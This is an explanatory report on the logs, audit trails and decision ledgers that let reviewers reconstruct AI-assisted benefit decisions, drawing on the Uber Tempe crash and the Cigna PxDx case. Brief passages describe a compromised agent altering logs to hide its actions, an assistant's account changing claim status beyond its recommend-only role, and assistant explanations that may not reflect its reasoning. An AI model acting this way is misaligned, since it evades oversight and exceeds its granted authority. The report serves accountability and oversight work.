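Each machine stamps its spans with its own clock, so clock differences can put the remaining steps in the wrong order. If the document store's clock is two seconds fast, its search span will seem to start after the model call that used the results. The links between spans still show which step started which, so an engineer can usually spot the error within one trace. Comparing separate records is harder, particularly if one uses local time and the other uses UTC, the international reference time. In much of the EU, a document uploaded at 00:30 on 2 March would have a UTC timestamp of 23:30 on 1 March, which could matter if a deadline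 fell at midnight.

Field names change too. Each version of the conventions from 1.37 to 1.41, released in 2025 and 2026, changed the part on generative AI, according to a timeline by the database company Greptime (2026). Version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and the conventions did not add a standard span for retrieval until version 1.40. OpenTelemetry says existing software written for version 1.36 or earlier should keep the old names by default, so two parts of the same system can use different names for the same fact. A reviewer who searches only for the new name gets no results from the older part and can easily mistake this for a gap in the record.

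The conventions are likely to change further. They have moved to their own repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*. Wang dates the move to June 2026 and reports that on 21 August the new repository still had the status "Development" and no official release. An office that archives traces should therefore store the version of the conventions with them, along with a list of any custom fields.

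### What telemetry does best

Of the three records, telemetry best shows the order and timing of steps inside the software. Suppose a nightly job makes new uploads in the document store searchable, and the job failed on the night of 2 March. In that case, the corrected payslip was in the system from 1 March, as the claimant says, but the assistant could not find it on the morning of 3 March. The job's traces and logs would show the failure, but a case record, which describes the decision, probably would not.

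Telemetry can also reveal silent fallbacks, in which the software replaces a failed or busy component with another. If the requested model is overloaded, for example, a gateway might send the claim to a smaller one. The caseworker sees an ordinary recommendation, but the trace records different names for the requested model and the model that responded. Tail sampling that keeps errors would keep this trace if the first model had returned an error before the switch. If the gateway had chosen the smaller model from the start, every step would look normal, so the error rule would not keep the trace.

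The third use is finding patterns across many cases, and even sampled data work well for this. Suppose the indexing fault affected 2 percent of the month's claims, or 800 people. A random sample of 4,000 traces would contain about 80 of them. The usual margin of error for a sample of that size is about 0.4 percentage points, so the office could estimate that the fault affected between 1.6 and 2.4 percent of claims, or roughly 640 to 960. Most of the people affected will not have complained. The office could identify only the 80 or so in the sample from the traces, and would have to find the others by comparing upload dates in the case files.

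### What developers log in practice

All of these uses depend on developers having recorded the right things. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) studied 85 machine-learning projects on GitHub whose code or discussions showed some concern for privacy, fairness, explainability or safety. It found 2,937 relevant logging statements (lines of code that write an entry to a log) and classified a sample of 340 by hand.

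Of the sampled logging statements, 73.2 percent recorded no metric, and most of these wrote general information or debugging messages. Another 14.1 percent recorded training settings, 5 percent recorded performance measures such as accuracy, and 4.4 percent recorded the model's learned parameters. When the researchers asked developers whether their logging supported responsible AI, one of the 12 who replied said they wanted to capture only system events and data flow, to fix performance problems and check for leaks.

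The study supports the view that developers log mainly for themselves, but the 73.2 percent figure does not measure how useful the logs would be to a reviewer. The researchers looked for metrics such as fairness scores. A message that the software had opened a certain file would count as "no metric", but in the benefit case it would help a reviewer more than any fairness score. The projects are also open source, and much of their code is for training models, so they may differ from the systems that public offices buy.

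AI agents now write some of this code. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,550 sets of code changes submitted by coding agents with 3,276 submitted by people, across 81 established open-source projects. Agents changed logging statements less often than people did in 58.4 percent of the projects. Where both added logging statements, agents added 30 percent more per 1,000 lines of code.

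Telling the agents what to log did not help much. Only 4.7 percent of the instructions in the study mentioned logging, and agents failed to comply with 67 percent of the requests. People made 72.5 percent of the later repairs to logging, usually without raising the problem in a review. Ouatiti and colleagues suggest automatic checks instead of written instructions. That seems sensible for a benefit system too, since a test can block any new version of the assistant that fails to record which documents it opened. The study covers the logging code that agents write for other software, not how well anyone records what agents do when they run.

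Logging statements that exist today may also change. *Automated File-Level Logging Generation for Machine Learning Applications using LLMs*, a 2025 paper, *Automated File-Level Logging Generation for Machine Learning Applications using LLMs* (2025)

### The Tempe crash

The investigation of a fatal crash in 2018 shows how much a detailed machine log can contribute and what investigators had to find elsewhere. On the night of 18 March, a test car running Uber's automated driving system, with a human operator behind the wheel, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its final report in November 2019.

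The car had stored a log of its processing, so the investigators could show how the system classified Herzberg as the car approached her at about 44 miles an hour. Lidar, in the table below, is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Not moving, not in the car's path |
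| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving, not in the car's path |
| About 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Either not moving or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving, not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | Other | Partly in the car's path; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; held back any action for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began to slow the car |

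The system detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian. A record of only the final output would have shown a late alert. From the full sequence, investigators could see that the sensors had detected her in time and that the problem was in how the software then handled the detection.

The investigators could not tell from the log why the software behaved this way, so they needed information about its design. Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it kept treating a person walking steadily across the road as a new, stationary object. The designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. They had built in the one-second delay to avoid braking hard for false alarms.

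The driving log also did not show what the operator was looking at. Video from inside the car showed her repeatedly looking down, and a streaming company's records showed that her phone had been playing a television programme. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it also criticised Uber's weak supervision of its operators. Similarly, a complete trace of the benefit assistant would not show whether the caseworker had checked its work.

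Recording rules for vehicles have expanded since then. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021 in countries that apply it, requires cars with automated lane-keeping to record when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, or begins an emergency manoeuvre. In the United States, the road safety regulator ordered companies in 2021 to report certain crashes involving automated systems, and changed the reporting thresholds in 2025. Another US rule, issued in December 2024, applies to cars that have an event data recorder, which stores data such as speed and braking. It lengthens the period the recorder must cover before a crash from 5 seconds to 20, and raises the rate from two readings a second to ten. None of these rules requires a log of how the software classified what it detected, so investigators of a similar crash would still depend on what the developer had chosen to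 store.

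## Security audit logs: who accessed or changed what

Security staff can't sample an audit log the way engineers sample traces, because a discarded entry might have recorded a break-in. The audit log is also kept longer, so it is the technical record most likely to still exist when the complaint arrives in October.

### What an entry contains

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) requires each audit record to establish the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people, programs or objects involved. NIST's notes on this control, reproduced in STIGViewer's *Content of Audit Records*, suggest fields that can provide this information, such as timestamps, network addresses, file names, user or process identifiers, and success or failure indicators.

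The catalogue lets the organisation choose which events to log, but requires it to explain why those events are adequate for investigating an incident afterwards and to review the choice periodically. Timestamps must use UTC or have a known offset from it, which prevents the confusion over uploads around midnight.

Some of the controls that would help a reviewer most are not in every set of requirements. *Audit and Accountability (AU)*, from FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, shows which audit controls apply to each class of service. Two of these controls appear only in Class D, which has the most controls: strong proof that a particular person, or a process acting for that person, approved or changed data, and a single audit trail that puts events from different components in reliable time order. An office that asks a supplier only for "NIST-compliant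 logging" might get neither.

*Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023) is a draft update of NIST's 2006 guide to managing logs. It advises organisations to decide which events and fields each system must log and which it must not, how to synchronise clocks, and how to check that logging is working. NIST was still working through public comments on the draft when it updated its project page, *Log Management* (2021), in November 2025, so the 2006 guide remains the latest final version.

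### The entries for the benefit claim

Suppose the city office logs uploads, reads, changes to claims and updates to the search index, which is the list that the assistant uses to find documents. The relevant entries might look like this:

| Time (UTC+1) | Event | Where | Source | Account and object | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March, 18:22:10 | Upload file | Document store | City web portal | Claimant's account; new payslip | Success |
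| 2 March, 02:00:07 | Refresh index | Search index | Job scheduler | Indexing account; claim documents | Failure |
| 3 March, 02:00:05 | Refresh index | Search index | Job scheduler | Indexing account; claim documents | Success |
| 3 March, 09:14:00 | Read file | Document store | Assistant's server | Assistant's account; old payslip | Success |
| 3 March, 09:14:52 | Change status to "refused" | Claims system | Office computer | Caseworker's account; the claim | Success |

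The first entry settles the dispute about the date by showing that the corrected payslip was successfully uploaded to the document store on 1 March, as the claimant says. The fourth shows that the assistant opened the older payslip. No entry shows it opening the corrected one, so if the office was logging all reads, the assistant did not open that payslip and could not have misread the figure in it.

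The likely explanation is the failed refresh, which was the first to run after the new payslip arrived. The successful refresh on 3 March skipped the payslip because, in this example, the job picks up only documents uploaded since the last scheduled run. A reviewer has to check the job's settings to find this out, and could otherwise easily assume that the index was up to date by the time of the decision.

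The entries show that the refresh failed and that the assistant later read the old payslip, but not that the failure caused the assistant to read it. The trace of the assistant's search would have helped establish the cause, but the office deleted its traces in April.

None of the entries includes the reason for the refusal, so they would look the same if the office had refused the claim because the claimant lived outside the city. "Success" in the last row means only that the claims system saved the change, and a correct refusal would produce the same entry.

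It makes more sense for the office to record the reason in the decision ledger, where access rules can suit appeals officers, than to add a field for it to the audit log. The catalogue allows extra content in the log, but NIST suggests considering a limit, because information that the audit does not need can mislead people, make important entries harder to find and increase the risk to privacy. For example, security staff looking for an intruder do not need to know a claimant's income.

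Two optional controls would come closer to showing what the assistant looked for and what the caseworker saw. One logs the search terms that people or programs use on personal data. The other, session auditing, can record a user's screen or keystrokes. FedRAMP's baselines include neither. NIST advises organisations to use session auditing only in well-defined situations, such as when they suspect a specific person, and to consult lawyers and privacy officials. Recording every caseworker's screen all day in case someone appeals would be hard to reconcile with that advice.

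### Changes to the AI system

Audit logs commonly cover changes to accounts, permissions and system settings. The NIST catalogue has a control for logging privileged functions, which are actions ordinary users are not allowed to take, such as creating accounts or disabling security controls. An AI system adds several settings that can change its recommendations even when the program code stays the same. The audit controls do not list these settings, so the office has to add them to its own list of events to log.

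| What changes | How it could affect a benefit claim | What the entry should include |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The new model reads scanned tables less accurately | Exact old and new versions |
| Prompt template, the standing instructions into which the software inserts each claim | An edit tells the assistant to use the first payslip it finds | A version number or hash of both texts |
| Decision threshold | The assistant recommends refusal at 80 percent confidence instead of 90 | Old and new values |
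| Retrieval index | The assistant can't find recent uploads | Result of each refresh, with the number of documents added and skipped |
| Tool permissions | The assistant can no longer list all the files in a claim | The permission and the account that lost or gained it |
| Safety filters | A filter for suspicious files starts to withhold ordinary scans | Old and new settings |

For each change, the entry should also show who made it, who approved it and when it took effect. A saved change may not reach every server immediately. If an administrator had saved a new prompt at 09:00 on 3 March and the servers had picked it up over the next half hour, a claim opened at 09:14 might have used either version. The log of changes can't resolve this, which is one more reason to keep version numbers in the case entry.

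A failed refresh leaves the index unchanged, so if the office logged only completed changes, the log would not show the failure on 2 March. Logging failed attempts solves this problem. Logging document counts also helps reveal documents missing from the index. If claimants uploaded 1,900 documents on 1 March and neither of the next two refreshes added them, someone comparing the counts could spot the gap before any claimant complained.

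If the supplier runs the assistant on its own servers, it may replace the model or adjust a filter, and the change will appear only in the supplier's log, even if the office's own log is complete. The NIST catalogue has a control for coordinating audit information between organisations. In practice, the office needs a contract that obliges the supplier to announce such changes and provide the log entries on request.

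### When an AI agent acts for a person

The entries in the benefit case are clear partly because the assistant has its own account. If it had used the caseworker's credentials, the log would show the caseworker's account opening the old payslip at 09:14:00. A reviewer would conclude that the caseworker had looked at the document, when only the assistant had.

A service account shared by several programs avoids this mistake but causes others. If the assistant and the indexing job used the same account, the reviewer might not be able to tell which of them had opened the payslip. The account name also would not show which caseworker's request had led to the read. NIST suggests that organisations consider recording the identities of the individuals who use a group account, and the same reasoning applies to programs.

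*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts from universities and industry to set out what a report on a security incident involving an AI agent should contain. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps, often by using other software as tools. The paper recommends recording whether the agent acted as a user, with that user's permissions, or under its own non-human identity. Because this can change between tool calls, the report should give the identity used for each one. It should also include the whole delegation chain, beginning with the person or agent that started the task.

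The paper's list separates what an agent could do from what it did. It includes the tools available to the agent and the tools it used, as well as the autonomy its designers allowed and the autonomy it exercised. In a benefit office, the written policy might be that the assistant only makes recommendations, while the log shows its account changing the status of claims. The list is expert opinion, and the paper does not test it on real investigations. It also concerns attacks, and the benefit office example does not involve one. But a reviewer needs to know who did what in either situation, so the fields on identity and delegation should apply well there too.

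OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard published in 2020, draws the central distinction, between impersonation and delegation. It covers the access tokens that programs present to each other as proof of permission. With impersonation, the receiving system can't distinguish the program from the person it acts for, whereas a delegation token can name both, along with any earlier programs that passed on the task.

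For the read at 09:14:00, a good delegated entry would contain:

- the caseworker for whom the assistant was acting
- the assistant's own identity and version
- any other program that passed on the request
- the permission it used, such as reading documents in this claim only, and when that permission expired
- a correlation identifier for the claim.

Even this entry would not show that the caseworker knew which payslip the assistant had opened, because the caseworker opened a claim and the software chose the document.

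Pustozerova and colleagues also list authentication tokens among the things to document, because investigators can use them to trace an action to its origin. Logging the tokens themselves is risky, since anyone who can read the log might use one that is still valid. Scarfone and Souppaya tell organisations to check whether their logs capture passwords, private keys or access tokens. The office can keep actions traceable without exposing tokens by logging an identifier or a hash of each token instead.

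Identity is harder to trace when one agent starts another. Chan, Ezell and colleagues proposed agent identifiers in *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), which would show an outside service whether it was dealing with an AI agent and which one. They pointed out that a service has information only about the agent activity that reaches it, and that methods for detecting when an agent has created a sub-agent were lacking. The document store might therefore log the main assistant's name when a sub-agent with different instructions had opened the payslip. The software that starts sub-agents is best placed to prevent this, by giving each one its own identity.

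Some agents operate a website by clicking on it, as a person would. The log may then record only the position of a click, which is of little use unless someone can establish that the "approve" button was there at the time. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend translating such events into meaningful actions, but they say that how to do this is an open research problem.

### Does an access entry show that someone read a document?

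Hospitals offer the best evidence on this question because they have long had to log access to patient records. *Opportunities to use electronic health record audit logs to improve cancer care* explains that the Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, requires these logs. Researchers now use them to study how doctors spend their time. The article stresses that people still have to interpret the entries and check them against real behaviour, ideally by having an observer follow staff and time what they do.

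In *Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool*, Yan, Husby and colleagues (2022) compared estimates from the audit log with times recorded by observers during 101 visits to nine doctors at three primary care clinics in California. The differences were below 0.8 minutes for measures such as the length of the visit and the doctor's time in the examination room.

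This is good agreement for appointments that often last 15 minutes or more, but it probably overstates the log's accuracy somewhat, because the researchers used the observed visits to build their method as well as to test it. The log could not show when a doctor entered or left the room, since neither action involves the computer. The researchers filled these gaps, which they called "black holes", with estimates based on the observed visits. They also examined the visits with the largest discrepancies and adjusted the method accordingly.

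An error of 0.8 minutes hardly matters for a whole appointment but can be large for a single decision. The caseworker took only that long, 48 seconds, before confirming the refusal. The claims system can measure the time between two clicks much more precisely, but what the person was doing between them remains uncertain.

Yan and colleagues counted doctors' clicks and treated more clicks as a sign that the doctors had reviewed more information. That assumption is reasonable for comparing thousands of visits, but the study tested only timing, so the observers' data can't confirm that a doctor took in any particular test result.

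Estimates of reading time depend heavily on how researchers define activity. The review *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* found 58 articles that measured how long people were actively using a record system. Only 34 explained how they defined activity or cited an article that did. Some used a measure from Epic, a large supplier of these systems, that sets the threshold for inactivity at five seconds. Under a rule like this, a caseworker who studied a payslip for 20 seconds without touching the mouse could appear inactive for most of that time, and one who scrolled through it while talking to a colleague would appear active.

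A read entry is fairly weak evidence that someone considered a document. It shows that an account requested a file and the system supplied it. The software may have loaded the file for a preview, or the caseworker may have opened it and looked only at the name.

A missing entry can be more informative. If the office was logging all reads and the caseworker's account never opened the new payslip, the caseworker almost certainly did not read it in the document store. The reviewer still has to rule out other routes, such as a paper copy or a colleague's screen. The caseworker has no logged read of the old payslip either, but the recommendation page might have displayed the assistant's copy without creating a new entry. The office needs a record of what the page contained to settle that.

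### Common failures

All of this depends on whether the office had turned on read logging. An organisation may log changes but not reads because reads are so numerous. If the benefit office's assistant opens five documents for each claim, it generates 200,000 read entries a month for 40,000 final decisions. Cost can also be an obstacle. Scarfone and Souppaya note that some organisations need to upgrade a software licence to get the log data they want. Without read entries, the reviewer would know that the new payslip had arrived but not which payslip the assistant had opened.

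Even after someone has set up logging correctly, an upgrade, a patch or a new setting may change what a system logs. Administrators also sometimes reduce logging temporarily when too many identical entries threaten to overwhelm it. The office should therefore keep a dated history of its logging settings. Otherwise, a reviewer in October who finds no record of anyone opening the new payslip can't tell whether nobody opened it or the system wasn't logging reads that day.

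Full storage is a more ordinary problem. NIST lists overwriting the oldest records among the actions an organisation can choose when logging fails, along with shutting down the system or no longer generating records. Overwriting keeps the service running, but it destroys the oldest entries first, so the records of a decision made in March may be gone by the time someone complains about it in October.

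NIST warns that privileged users who are being audited might block logging or alter the records, and it recommends separating control of the audit log from other administrative powers. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a compromised agent might also manipulate logs to hide what it has done, so the assistant's account should have no permission to change or delete entries.

Product faults can also leave an AI assistant's file access unlogged, even when the customer has chosen the right settings. A regular test can reveal many of these gaps, whatever their cause. For example, the office could have the assistant open a known document in a dummy claim every morning, then check the log and raise an alert if the matching read entry is missing.

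## The decision ledger: what to record for each case

Even a complete audit log would leave out the income ceiling, the recommendation, what the caseworker's screen showed and the reason for the refusal. The office has to save these facts in a decision ledger when it makes the decision, because nobody can reliably recover them seven months later.

### The fields of an entry

No standard format covers a whole decision, so the office has to design its own. The fields below cover a reviewer's questions about the decision, what the office told the claimant, and what happened afterwards. Whether the entry stays intact depends on how the office stores it.

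| Field | What the office records | What a reviewer can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Case and decision identifiers | Claim number, decision number, time, and the correlation identifier used in the trace and audit log | Which decision this is and where the related records are |
| Evidence | Every document in the file, with its version, upload time and hash; which ones the assistant opened | On which evidence the office decided |
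| Model and configuration | Exact versions of the model, prompt and search index | Which system produced the output |
| AI output | The recommendation, the figures behind it and any stated uncertainty | What the assistant contributed |
| Rule | The rule, its version and the values applied | Under which rule the office decided |
| Shown to the human | The content of the screen | What the caseworker could have known from it |
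| Human action | Documents opened, figures changed and the final choice, with times | What the caseworker did and what the office decided |
| Reasons | The reason given at the time | Why the caseworker agreed or disagreed |
| Authority | The caseworker's power to decide, and the approval of the system for this use | Who authorised the decision and the system |
| Notice | A copy of the letter and the date the office sent it | What the claimant knew, and when deadlines began |
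| Appeal and correction | Later entries that refer to this one | Whether the decision still stands |

The list of documents should come directly from the document store. If the ledger copied it from the search index, the list would omit the newer payslip for the same reason the assistant missed it, and the reviewer would see no sign of a problem.

The list also has to show which document is current. Both payslips are genuine, so a reviewer needs to know that the claimant submitted the second to replace the first. James Alan Miller gives a similar example in the TechTarget article of a customer account that may look active in one system while another has a compliance hold on it.

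The office should save the assistant's output before anyone edits it. If a caseworker corrects a figure, the entry should include both values so that a reviewer can tell the assistant's mistakes from the caseworker's. Any explanation the assistant gives should be recorded in the same field, as part of its output, because it may not reflect how the assistant reached its recommendation.

### The entry for the benefit claim

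A short entry for the refusal of 3 March might look like this, with times in UTC+1 and hashes cut to their first characters:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and decision | Claim HB-20817, decision 1, 3 March 2026, 09:14:52. Correlation identifier 7c1e |
| Evidence in the file | Payslip A, uploaded 12 February, hash 9f2c. Payslip B, uploaded 1 March at 18:22:10, submitted as a correction of payslip A, hash 41d8 |
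| Evidence the assistant opened | Payslip A |
| Model and configuration | Deployment D-12: assistant 3.2, model-a-2026-01, prompt 14, search index of 3 March |
| AI output | Monthly income 2,600 euros, read with 97 percent confidence. Recommendation: refuse |
| Rule | Housing-benefit income rule, 2026 edition. Ceiling: 2,200 euros a month |
| Shown to the caseworker | Summary screen, version 6, from 09:14:04: income, confidence, ceiling and recommendation. A link to the documents, but no payslip |
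| Human action | Opened no documents. Changed no figures. Refused benefit from 1 March 2026, 48 seconds after the summary appeared |
| Reason | Menu choice: "Income above ceiling". No comment |
| Authority | Caseworker 117, authorised to decide claims. System approval AP-9, version 2 |
| Notice | Letter sent 4 March with the income figure, the ceiling and the deadline for requesting a review |
| Appeal and correction | Added 12 October 2026: complaint received, deletion suspended. No correction yet |

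If the entry is true, the caseworker did not overlook the newer payslip on the screen, because the screen showed only a summary based on the superseded one. The audit log did not settle this. The entry doesn't explain why the assistant opened payslip A, so the reviewer also needs the audit log's record of the failed index refresh.

The 97 percent confidence score is worth recording because it may have reassured the caseworker. It applies only to the software's reading of the digits on payslip A, which was correct, and does not indicate whether a newer payslip existed.

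An office can record what a screen contained by storing the screen's layout version and the values that filled it, which takes less storage than saving a picture for every claim. Like a read entry in the audit log, this record shows what the software supplied, but not what the caseworker took in.

### Recording who approved the system

The authority field contains only a reference to an approval, because the office approved the assistant once for all claims. The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues proposed in January 2026 is designed for such approvals. It covers a language model from the choice of base model through training, testing, deployment and monitoring, and records human approvals in the same sequence as technical changes.

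Their design has three layers, called capture, store and use. In the capture layer, small pieces of software called emitters write an event when, for example, a training run ends, a new version goes live or someone changes a prompt template. People add three further types of event:

- an approval, which authorises something such as a dataset, a model version or a wider rollout
- a risk waiver, which allows a departure from a normal control for a limited time or scope
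- an attestation, which is a statement that, for example, the evaluation is complete or the licences are in order.

Each of these records lists the person responsible, their rationale or statement, the systems covered, any conditions and the supporting documents. Many organisations keep such decisions in emails and tickets, where a reviewer may never find them.

The store layer keeps events in an append-only sequence linked by hashes. Organisations that don't want to share raw logs can instead exchange signed references to events, with a few harmless fields such as a model's version number. This would suit the city office and its supplier, since each has part of the history. In the use layer, an auditor can check the sequence for changes, build a timeline for one deployment, compare two versions and export the relevant events. The system can also log these exports to record who inspected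 what.

All events share a core schema:

| Fields | Content |
|---|---|
| `event_id`, `timestamp`, `event_type` | Which event this is, when it happened and what kind it is |
| `system`, `actor` | Where the event happened and who or what caused it |
| `model_id`, `dataset_id`, `deployment_id` | The model, data and live installation concerned |
| `details` | Anything specific to this type of event |
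| `prev_hash`, `curr_hash`, `sig` | Hashes that link the event to the one before, and an optional signature |

A sector can add its own requirements in a profile. For example, a profile for high-risk systems could require an approval before any deployment is complete.

Ojewale and colleagues demonstrated part of the design in a small open-source Python library. One component plugs into a popular tool for training models and records settings and results. Another runs in a web service and records response times and hashes of requests and responses. Compliance staff enter the details of an approval, waiver or attestation through a command-line program, which writes them to the same file. A verifier recalculates the hashes and reports the first mismatch.

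The demonstration is good evidence that engineers can add such a trail without rebuilding their systems. It doesn't show whether the trail helps reviewers reach better conclusions, a question Ojewale and colleagues leave to future research. Their two worked examples, a bank's mortgage chatbot and a hospital's note-writing assistant, are hypothetical.

### Why approvals and case entries need a link

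The core schema has no field for a case, a rule or what was on a caseworker's screen. An organisation could put these in `details`, but the trail is mainly a history of the system. In the mortgage scenario, Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that the bank would still have to analyse other logs and interview staff to find out why one customer received unsuitable advice.

A case ledger has the opposite gap, because an entry can't show whether the office was using the system as its managers had agreed. Suppose approval AP-9 allowed the assistant to recommend refusals on condition that caseworkers open the payslip before confirming. The entry for 3 March shows that the caseworker opened nothing, but a reviewer would need both records to see that the office broke its own condition. A search for other refusals under AP-9 would then show how often this happened.

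Or suppose a manager had signed a waiver suspending the condition during February and March to clear a backlog. The caseworker would then have followed instructions, and the reviewer's questions should go to the manager. A link to the approval alone would not show the waiver, so the reviewer also needs every waiver in force at 09:14 on 3 March. The simplest way to find them is to use the same deployment identifier in both records, which is why the example entry includes D-12.

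Ojewale and colleagues state that an audit trail can verify the order of events but can't show that one event caused another, and linking the records doesn't remove this limit. The recommendation appeared at 09:14:04 and the caseworker refused the claim at 09:14:52, but they might have refused it anyway, perhaps after remembering the claimant's income from an earlier application. To estimate how much recommendations influence decisions in general, the office could withhold them in a random sample of claims and compare the results.

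### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-known dispute over how much a human reviewer contributed concerns Cigna, a large US health insurer. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checks the patient's diagnosis against a list of those for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor for refusal.

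According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed refusals in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. A company spreadsheet listed 121,000 refusals by one doctor over two months, which would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each.

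Cigna replied that PxDx is simple code-matching software that involves no algorithms or AI and applies to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It said that it automatically pays 94 percent of the claims checked this way, that its medical directors review those whose codes don't match, and that the patient's doctor can resubmit a refused claim with an updated code. It didn't mention the 1.2-second figure. In a press release that July, Cigna (2023) called the media's portrayal inaccurate, and in its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx is an algorithm.

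Whether PxDx counts as AI matters little for record-keeping, because in either case a person signs a decision that software has prepared.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans required a medical director to decide whether treatment was necessary, and Cigna argued that it had met this requirement because its doctors used the tool. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected that argument, holding that the plans' plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". On a motion to dismiss, a court assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling is not a finding about how Cigna's doctors worked.

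The same order shows that claims can depend on less obvious fields of a case record. Three of the six plaintiffs lost two of their claims because Cigna had no PxDx letters on file for them. A Cigna medical officer had stated that every PxDx refusal produces such a letter. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx, but they offered no evidence to rebut the officer's statement. A fourth plaintiff had received a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx. The judge dismissed two of his claims as too late, partly because of that letter, but let a third continue because receiving a letter does not prove that he actually knew about the alleged breach.

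The rule field mattered as well. All six plaintiffs lost their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. One had quoted Cigna's coverage policy, but the judge pointed out that the policy is a set of guidelines for processing claims and may not match the plan. A benefit office could have the same problem if its assistant follows an internal guideline that summarises the law, so the ledger should cite both the guideline and the law.

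In August 2026, the parties reported in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. On 30 October, the California plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million people, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). Trial is set for 30 November 2027. A separate class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

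### What viewing time can show

A very short review time can rule out a careful review, since nobody can open a medical file, read it and compare it with a coverage policy in 1.2 seconds. But that figure is an average, and it may not describe any single case when people sign in batches. A doctor could study one file for 50 seconds, sign another 49 refusals without looking at them, and average about a second each. A ledger should therefore record how many cases the person confirmed with one click and which files they opened before doing so.

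Longer times are much harder to interpret. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* measured how long staff at cancer clinics spent on pop-up alerts about smoking. They spent an average of 53 seconds per patient visit completing the screening alert and 52 seconds postponing it. For a second alert, about support for quitting, they spent 50 seconds completing it and 67 seconds postponing it. Someone who saw only the times could not have told which staff had done the task.

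The caseworker's 48 seconds are similarly ambiguous, so the reviewer learns more from the fact that the caseworker opened no documents.

Review times are more informative when compared across many cases. If caseworkers spend as long on claims with one document as on claims with ten, they are probably not reading the documents. The office could test this directly by adding dummy claims in which the assistant's figure contradicts the payslip and counting how many the caseworkers catch.

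### How far to trust recorded reasons

Hospitals have long asked busy doctors to justify their decisions about a computer's advice. Prescribing software warns doctors about risks such as dangerous drug combinations, and a doctor who overrides a warning often has to select or type a reason. Overrides are common, and *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews the research on how often they happen and whether they are justified.

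The reasons users give for overriding alerts can be nearly worthless. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* examined more than 4 million overridden alerts at two Saudi hospitals. Users selected no reason for 37.7 percent of them. For another 43.3 percent, they selected "physician approved override", which only repeats that someone overrode the alert. Users typed a reason in fewer than 0.5 percent of cases, and 68 percent of what they typed was meaningless, such as a single letter or "Gjgfh".

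A reason that looks sensible may still be a poor one. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) studied 496 overrides of drug-interaction warnings in primary care. The most common reason, chosen in 43.9 percent of cases, was "will monitor as recommended". Reviewers judged 158 of the overrides (32 percent) inappropriate because of risks such as seizures or a severe drop in blood pressure.

That 32 percent measures whether the decisions were safe, not whether the stated reasons were true. A doctor may sincerely intend to monitor a patient who should never have received the drug. To test the stated reason, someone would have to check whether the doctor monitored the patient.

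Many recorded reasons are promises to act later. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, which concerned high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, users overrode 742 alerts. In 661 of these cases (89 percent), they selected a future action, such as repeating the measurement, reviewing the chart or talking to the patient. A ledger that accepts a promise as a reason should also record whether anyone later kept it.

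The reason in the benefit case, "income above ceiling", has a different weakness. It matched what was on the screen, and the caseworker probably believed it, but it was wrong about the claimant. The office would learn more by asking which document the caseworker relied on. The form should include "the summary only" as an option, because otherwise it would push caseworkers who had opened no documents to give a false answer.

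### Full content, references or hashes

An entry can contain a full copy of each document, a reference to where the document is stored, or only a hash. A full copy is easiest for a reviewer to use, but it puts claimants' payslips in another database that someone could break into. A reference is small and exposes little, but it is useless if the document store later deletes the file, and misleading if the store replaces the file under the same name. A hash is also small, but a reviewer can't recover the document from it.

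Ojewale and colleagues recommend that logs favour metadata over raw text and minimise personal content. For records of the system in use, they suggest storing hashes and redacted summaries, with pointers to fuller logs under stricter access controls. This reasonably answers the privacy objection, provided the office keeps the fuller logs as long as the ledger entry. If it redacted the 2,600 euro figure everywhere, it would protect the claimant's privacy but make it much harder for her to show that the decision was wrong.

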